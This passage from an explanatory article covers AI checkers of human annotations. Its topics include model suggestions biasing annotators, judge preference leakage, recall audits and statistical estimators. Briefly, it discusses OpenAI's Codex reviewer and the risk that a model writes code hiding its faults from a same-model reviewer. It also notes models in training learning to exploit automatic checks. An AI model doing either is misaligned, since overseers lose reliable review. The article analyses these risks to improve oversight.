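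Suggestions changed the labels a great deal. Without them, the majority's labels for the New York quotes overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. With GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was 81–87%, and for Llama's suggestions the assisted overlap was 65%. When only labels chosen by all five workers counted, the overlap with GPT-4 rose from 8% to 38% in the group with highlighted labels. People who were told that the suggestions came from AI didn't rate them as less helpful.

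This drift would have changed the conclusions of anyone studying the conversations. Unassisted workers found four quotes in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, making data the rarest of the personal motivations. Workers who saw GPT-4's list found 19, enough to tie for second most common. The higher number may be right, because a person scanning 20 possible labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to show which count was better.

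People in the experiment saw the suggestions before labelling, whereas a checker usually reviews a label that someone has already chosen, so a checker may influence people less. The models are also old, the themes were open to interpretation, and the crowd workers had no special knowledge of the communities. Experts who label matters of fact would presumably be harder to sway.

Labels can also drift without anyone changing their mind, if a project removes labels that differ from a model's or the annotators who gave them. *Auto-Features* removed two annotators' accounts for this reason, and people later confirmed that both annotators had been mistaken. Without that check, a project might remove a sound minority view.

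### Scores on labels that the model influenced

The MIT team also measured what happens when a company tests a model on labels that the model itself suggested. They used F1 = 2PR / (P + R), a score from 0 to 1, where P is the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key and R is the share of the answer key's labels that the model assigned.

GPT-4 scored 0.47 on average and Llama 0.44 against the labels of unassisted workers, but each model scored 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its own suggestions. The models' outputs were the same in both tests, and only the labels used to score them changed. The largest rise was GPT-4's on the theme of health education and support, from 0.20 to 0.76. That theme applied to only 13 quotes in the control group, so the figure is uncertain, but GPT-4's average gain of 0.32 over all 20 labels is much more reliable.

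Reviewing only the labels a model disagrees with can inflate its score too, even if every correction is right. Suppose that a model agrees with 800 of 1,000 test labels, but that 40 of these labels are wrong because the annotators made the same mistake as the model. Reviewers examine the 200 disagreements, find that the model was right about 100 of them, and correct those labels. The model's score rises from 80% to 90%, but it is right on only 860 items, or 86%, because the 40 shared mistakes were never reviewed. The corrections in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* came from a one-sided review of this kind.

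A judge can also inflate a model's score if the model learned from text the judge wrote. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller student model on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the students against each other.

The preference leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, but in 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and the win rate under GPT-4o is 20% higher than that. The score is the mean of this relative excess for the two students.

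For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, but about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. Both large scores involve Gemini, so the effect may depend heavily on the particular judge. For the pair with the largest score, the team varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
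| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge's preferences hardly weakened through two rounds of training. The judges failed to identify their students' answers when prompted, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart with 82% accuracy, so the students had evidently picked up some of their teachers' style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger for writing and programming.

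These students copied whole answers from a model, which is an extreme case for a project based on human annotations, similar to many annotators pasting model text. Another of the team's tests is closer to using a checker that only influences rankings. In that test, the large models compared pairs of existing answers and the students learned from those preferences, and the score was 5.2%. Leakage grew in proportion to the share of model-written data in the mixture, with no threshold below which it vanished. The most successful fix Li and colleagues tried was to correct the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, which reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

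### Annotators who write for the checker

Annotators have good reasons to learn what the checker accepts. They see its flags, they may worry about their pay, and the checker tends to flag the same things every time, unlike a human reviewer. If it flags answers without a source, for example, an annotator may learn to add one whether or not it supports the claim. No one seems to have published a measurement of this effect in human annotators.

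A company can't detect the problem by counting flags, because the count falls both when annotators improve and when they learn to avoid the checker. It would have to examine the work that the checker passed. If Uber's annotators made harmless edits just to satisfy the checker, that would be a mild case. Rubric writers at Surge AI deliberately reword criteria until a model gives the right verdict. That makes sense if a model will later grade with the rubric, but the wording may become tailored to one particular model. Tuning a checker such as Archie on examples it had already approved would also create circularity, by reinforcing the checker's existing tendencies.

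The nearest parallel is a model in training, which can learn to exploit an automatic check over very many attempts. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a code generator trained too hard against a checker may produce overly cautious or stylised code, so they don't use the same reviewer for training and for helping engineers. In her talk, Trębacz described the further risk that a model writes code in a way that hides its faults from the reviewer. An annotator gets far fewer attempts than a model, but she can read the checker's comments and work out what it will accept.

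### Evidence from outside the model

A checker can be useful even if it has the same knowledge as whoever did the work, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. Solving a Sudoku takes a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine kinds of task. One model answered, another accepted or rejected the answer, and the team calculated

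gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Gains were largest for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They were smaller for questions about science and general knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. This suggests that a checker is more likely to catch an expert's algebra mistake than a wrong historical date. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and the stronger reasoning models gained almost nothing that way, possibly because they already check their reasoning while solving the problem.

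Having the model solve the problem again without the submitted answer doesn't reliably remove the circularity. When Jin and colleagues tried this on the medical images, the models repeated the original error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases. A narrower test worked better. The model identified the smallest visible difference between the submitted answer and a rival one, such as which side of the body a finding is on. A fresh run of the same model, given neither answer, then recorded what the image showed on that point, and this record decided the verdict. The test caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also rejected 12% of the right ones. Most of the errors still got through because the same model was still reading the image.

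Running code or opening a source is a stronger check than the model's judgment alone, because the result doesn't come from the model. A program can crash even if the checker has labeled it correct. But the checker still chooses the tests and the sources. A model that is wrong about what a program is for could write both incorrect code and a test that the code passes. For a ranking based on taste, there may be no test to run or source to open.

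### OpenAI's reviewer on model-written code

The reviewer that OpenAI built into Codex is a good test of these arguments. It can run code and read the whole repository, but it uses the same underlying model as the Codex generator, given a different task. If shared errors were a serious problem even with this outside evidence, the reviewer should do worse on code that Codex wrote.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. In a test on known problems from OpenAI's own code, the reviewer found problems more often in human-written code than in Codex's at every level of computing time. Its performance on Codex's code also fell faster as computing time was reduced.

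OpenAI thinks the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code, so oversight "is not being meaningfully weakened". It suggests the lower recall may come from a difference in how hard the two kinds are to check. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that finding a fault takes only a few well-aimed checks, while writing a correct change takes a broad search. They acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure whether the model avoids its own checks, and that people and Codex write different kinds of changes.

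The difference between 46% and 53% is weak evidence for or against shared errors. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the generator, it will miss some of Codex's bugs, but the comments it does make could be just as good. The small difference could also arise because authors care less about code they didn't write. Recall is the more relevant measure, and the recall result is worrying because shared errors would produce it, although harder code would too.

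The recall test could also overstate how well the reviewer does on Codex's code. An earlier version of the reviewer had found the known problems used in the test, so the test would leave out bugs that Codex tends to write and every version of the reviewer tends to miss. To find such bugs, OpenAI would need people or unrelated models to examine a random sample of the Codex code that the reviewer passed.

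### When a different model family helps

The obvious remedy is to use a checker from another model family, which clearly helps against a model's leniency towards its own work. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, gains were larger when the checker came from a different family, and the gains shrank as the two models' solutions became more similar.

Adding a model from a new family also helps more than adding a new prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project to label the attributes of products sold online, used 21 judges combining different models and prompts. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Together the 21 judges did better than any single one, but they amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes.

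Among the strongest models, changing the provider may make very little difference. Across six frontier models, Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Company names also don't reliably indicate how different two models are. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the models.

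The errors of frontier models had much less in common with those of small open models, with a correlation of only 0.07. But low correlation alone isn't worth much, since a coin toss has a correlation of zero with everything. Suppose that a strong checker misses 20% of errors and a company adds a second one, so that a person reviews whatever either of them flags. With the formula for shared misses and these correlations, the results would be roughly as follows (the miss rates are invented):

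| Second checker | Its own miss rate | Correlation with the first | Errors that both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another strong model | 20% | 0.42 | 10.7% |
| A small open model | 35% | 0.07 | 8.3% |
| A coin toss | 50% | 0 | 10.0% |

The coin toss misses slightly fewer errors than the second strong model, but only because it also flags half of the correct annotations. The small model's advantage may also come partly from flagging correct annotations, so a company has to compare false alarms before choosing it.

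A small model may also do harm when the checkers vote, although Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small models to six frontier ones raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. On the first dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%, despite making similar errors. The datasets had only 400 and 300 items, and the results differed by a few items, so they don't settle which combination is best.

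Changing the model family will not help if the mistake comes from something all the models rely on, such as an ambiguous instruction or a widespread misconception. For example, the audit of medical questions kept some published answers that all twelve models had rejected.

Using models from different families may not prevent inflated scores either. In the MIT experiment, Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels but only 0.44 against people's. If GPT-4's suggestions had made the answer key more like its own labels, Llama would probably have scored higher on that key too, even though it had no part in making it.

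## Measuring what the checker misses

Companies usually have people review the submissions that a checker flags. This review measures the checker's precision, because someone decides whether each flag is right. It can't measure recall, because nobody looks for errors among the submissions that the checker passed.

Suppose a checker flags 1,000 of 10,000 submissions and reviewers confirm 600 of the flags. Precision is 60%, but recall could be anywhere from 6% (600 out of 9,600), if the other 9,000 submissions are all wrong, to 100%, if they are all correct. Reviewing more flags would not narrow that range.

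Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer screening, where doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test result is above a threshold, and so learn little about cancer in the other men. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a study that gives the definitive test only to people who already tested positive will overestimate sensitivity, the medical term for recall.

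*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) examines labels from a small language model that marked which of 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts were for remote jobs. Almost every job it marked as remote was remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, which a check of its precision would not have shown. It tended to catch short adverts that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once. Long adverts were mostly for better-paid jobs, so anyone using the labels would have understated the pay gap between remote and on-site work by nearly 40%. A checker of annotations could have the same weakness and miss errors mostly in the longest and most expensive submissions.

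### Auditing the unflagged submissions

To estimate recall, the company needs people to check a random sample of the 9,000 unflagged submissions. Suppose they check 300 and find 9 errors, or 3%. Then

- missed errors = 9,000 × 9/300 = 270
- recall = 600 / (600 + 270) = 69%
- error rate after fixing the confirmed errors = 270 / 10,000 = 2.7%.

Nine errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the error rate among unflagged submissions runs from about 1.6% to 5.6% (using Wilson's method, which suits small percentages). This corresponds to between 143 and 504 missed errors, and so to recall between 54% and 81%. Checking 1,200 unflagged submissions and finding 36 errors would narrow the range for recall to 62–75%.

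A very small audit can make the checker look better than it is. If 3% of the unflagged submissions are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 40% chance of containing no errors, and the estimated recall is then 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied the same problem in searches for relevant documents in lawsuits, and points out that people who evaluate their own system therefore have an incentive to take small samples. Small samples also overestimate recall on average. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25% but the average estimate is 31%, because finding too few errors raises the estimate by more than finding too many lowers it.

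Lawyers call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes lawyers' "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points. That margin assumes the worst case, in which half of the documents are relevant. If 3% were relevant, it would be about 0.7 points.

The company may prefer to focus its audit on the submissions that the checker passed with the least confidence, since that will turn up more errors to fix. To estimate the total number of missed errors, it must then weight each group's error rate by the group's size. Suppose auditors check 150 of the 1,000 least certain passes and find 12 errors, then check 150 of the other 8,000 and find 3. The estimate is 80 missed errors in the smaller group and 160 in the larger, or 240 in total. Applying the combined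 rate of 15 in 300 to all 9,000 would give 450.

Even with the right weights, this design is slightly less precise than a plain random sample of 300, because each error found in the larger group represents 53 submissions. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found a similar effect when they simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and audited 200. Auditing the same number from every group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Sampling in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 expected without grouping. Neither method required the model's confidence to be accurate.

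### What happens to precision on cleaner data

Toloka's published accuracy (89.1%), precision (75.6%) and recall (79.5%) for fail verdicts imply that about 24% of its test submissions were faulty. Most customers would hope for a much lower share of faulty submissions, and precision would be lower at that share.

To estimate the precision on cleaner data, one first needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good submissions that the checker fails. Of 1,000 submissions like those in the test, 236 would be faulty and the checker would catch 188 of them. At a precision of 75.6%, it would also raise 61 false alarms, which is 7.9% of the 764 good submissions. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, the results for 1,000 submissions are:

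| Share faulty | Faulty submissions caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23.6% | 188 | 61 | 76% |
| 5% | 40 | 75 | 35% |
| 1% | 8 | 79 | 9% |

The assumption that both rates stay the same is doubtful. Toloka chose hard cases for its test, so the checker may raise fewer false alarms on routine work. But the few errors left in a careful project may be unusually hard to find.

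These rates can change a lot even when the task looks the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Mistral Large accepted one model's right answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. For the other model, the difference was 9 points, so the verdicts barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A checker that tests well on one group of annotators could similarly fail on another.

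In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) calculated how models that check whether academic citations are real would perform if only 2% of citations were fabricated, a rate they consider realistic for conference papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision of the checkers they ranked, at about 16%, but it caught only 48% of the fabricated citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92%, with a precision of about 10%. In 10,000 citations, Gemini would catch about 95 of the 200 fabricated ones and raise 490 false alarms, while Claude would catch 183 and raise about 1,580. Which is more useful depends on how much harm missed fabrications and false alarms do.

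### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Trębacz and colleagues express this trade-off as a formula for the value of showing someone a possible problem:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A flag is worth showing if its value is above zero. Since P(incorrect) is 1 − P(correct), the formula can be rearranged to give the lowest probability at which this happens:

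threshold = (cost of verification + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose catching an error saves a company $50, checking a flag costs $10, and a false alarm costs another $5 because the annotator has to dispute it. The threshold is 15/55, or 27%. If catching an error saves $200 instead, the threshold drops to 7%.

The threshold applies to each flag, so a checker with good average precision can still raise many flags that aren't worth reading. In the citation example, switching from Gemini to Claude adds 88 real catches and about 1,090 false alarms, so only about 7.5% of the additional flags are correct. With the verification and false-alarm costs above, these flags would be worth reading only if catching a fabricated citation saved nearly $200.

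The company also needs a realistic value for P(correct). A model's stated confidence is a poor estimate, since Choi and colleagues found that eight models overstated their accuracy on questions with images by 10 to 60 percentage points. The company can get a better estimate by grouping past flags by the checker's score and counting how many flags in each group reviewers confirmed. To find out whether a lower threshold would be worthwhile, it has to audit some submissions that scored just below the current threshold.

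A filter that discards data before training needs a lower threshold, because nobody reads its flags. Without verification, the threshold in the example falls from 27% to 5/55, or 9%. This is why Trębacz and colleagues tolerate more false alarms when filtering training data than in the reviewer for engineers. If false alarms lead readers to ignore correct comments, each one can also do more harm than the last.

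A filter's false alarms do little harm only if the discarded data is easy to replace. If discarding a good expert solution wastes $500 and letting a bad one through costs $50, the filter should discard a solution only when the probability that it is bad exceeds 500/550, or about 91%.

### Seeded errors, blind reviews and audits

The audit above took 300 checks to find nine errors. Planting errors in the data gives a more precise estimate of recall for less work. If a company plants 100 errors and the checker flags 69, the 95% interval for recall is 59–77%, compared with 54–81% from the audit. But this is recall on the planted errors, and it doesn't show how many real errors the data contains.

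Planted errors can be easier or harder to find than real ones. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger report that fabricated citations found in practice usually have several defects, while citations they altered on purpose rarely had more than one. Citations with several defects are easier to catch, so recall on the altered ones may understate recall on real ones. In other projects, recall on planted errors may be too high because people tend to plant obvious mistakes. CriticGPT's training data had too few of the bugs that trainers seldom thought to plant. A planted set will also omit any type of error that nobody at the company knows about.

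In a blind second review, another annotator does the same task without seeing the original annotation or the checker's verdict. Neither can influence her, so she may find errors that nobody anticipated. For an expert answer, this means paying for the whole task again, and someone has to decide who is right when the two annotators differ. If both misread the instructions in the same way, their answers will match and the review will miss the error. Where several answers are acceptable, many differences won't be errors.

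It usually takes less work to show the auditor the original annotation but hide whether the checker flagged it. She can't defer to a verdict she hasn't seen, but a plausible annotation may still persuade her. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three reviewers each examined 60 labels that GPT-6 Astra Pro had proposed for errors in AI agents' plans, and they confirmed every label. The paper calls this confirmation rather than independent agreement, because the reviewers hadn't labelled the plans from scratch. The labels may all be right, but reviewers who deferred to the model would have produced the same result.

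The auditor may also need to work without other information. When a person read Farahat's job adverts with the salary visible, the link between pay and being labelled remote was about three times as strong as when the salary was hidden. This evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason to hide an annotator's name or past accuracy from the auditor. But hiding information can also cause mistakes. Deleting every sentence that mentioned pay would have removed the only sign of remote work from 6–12% of the adverts.

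Auditors' mistakes matter more when real errors are rare. Suppose the auditor in the main example wrongly rejects 1% of correct submissions. Then about three of her nine "errors" are false alarms, the checker missed about 180 errors instead of 270, and recall is 77% instead of 69%. Having a second expert review the nine findings would fix this with little work. Finding the errors she overlooked in the other 291 submissions takes much more work, and if she and the checker have the same misconceptions, the audit will overestimate recall.

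### Combining model labels with a few human ones

Sometimes a company only needs to know what share of its annotations are wrong, for instance to compare two suppliers. The share that the checker flags is a biased answer, because the checker makes mistakes. A small human audit gives an unbiased answer, but an imprecise one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two:

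estimate = average model label over all items − average of (model label − human label) over the audited items

Here the model label is 1 if the checker flags a submission and 0 if it doesn't, and the human label is 1 if the submission is wrong and 0 if it isn't. In the main example, the checker flags 10% of the submissions. Suppose auditors take a new random sample of 300 from all 10,000 submissions, flagged or not. The checker flagged 30 of the 300, and the auditors find that 26 of the 300 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 10% − (30 − 26)/300, or 8.7%.

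The subtraction removes the checker's bias however bad the checker is, as long as the audited items are a random sample and the checker hasn't learned from their human labels. Its 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (model label − human label) / n + variance of model label / N)

where n is the number of audited items and N the number of other items. In the example, this gives 8.7% ± 3.0 points. Ignoring the checker and using only the 26 errors in 300 would give ± 3.2, so the checker hardly helps. It disagrees with the auditors on 20 of the 300 items, which is a lot compared with the number of errors.

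With a worse checker, the combined estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, for the model labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimator as

estimate = average human label in the audit + λ × (average model label elsewhere − average model label in the audit)

If the audit happens to include too many flagged submissions, it will probably also include too many errors, and the second term corrects for that. Setting λ to 0 ignores the checker, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value in the example is about 0.55, which narrows the interval to ± 2.5 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take a sample of about 470.

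In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) give a rule of thumb that the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the model's scores and people's. They derived it for comparing translation systems. The checker in the example has a correlation of 0.61 with the auditors, so it saves about 37%. A checker with a correlation of 0.3 would save only 9%.

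The company can save more by choosing which items people label. In confidence-driven inference, which Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, the model labels every item and states its confidence. A program learns from the human labels so far how confidence relates to mistakes, and gives each item a probability π of going to a person, which is higher where a mistake seems likelier. The estimate is the average over all items of

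λ × model label + (human label − λ × model label) / π

where the second part counts only for the items that a person labelled. An item with a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore counts ten times if a person labels it, which makes up for similar items that nobody labelled. The method reduced the human labels needed by more than 25% in studies of politeness, opinions on global warming and political bias.

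An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can work without any human labels from the new project if the checker's error rates are already known:

share wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If Toloka's checker failed 11.5% of a new batch, the rates from its test would give an estimate of (0.115 − 0.079) / (0.795 − 0.079), or 5%, for the share of annotations that were actually bad. If its false-alarm rate on this batch were 6% instead, the estimate would be 7.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for models that grade answers, with the error rates estimated from a set of human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's error rates from 164 pairs of comments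 labelled by people, then used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. They acknowledge that this assumes the same error rates for every pair.

When human labels from the project itself are available, prediction-powered inference uses them more efficiently than the older correction, as Chen and colleagues prove. The choice of method can determine whether a checker is worth using for this purpose. Choi and colleagues tested the older correction on 56 pairings of a model with a judge. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings on one set of questions, and in none on a second set. By their formula, the checker in the main example would require about 1.6 times as many human labels as a simple random audit. With the weighted method, the same checker requires more than a third fewer labels than the audit.

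In most audits, people look at the results as they come in, and none of these formulas accounts for that. If a manager keeps auditing until the error rate looks acceptable, an ordinary 95% interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, developed intervals that stay valid no matter when the audit stops. In a test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to a width of 10 percentage points, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method.
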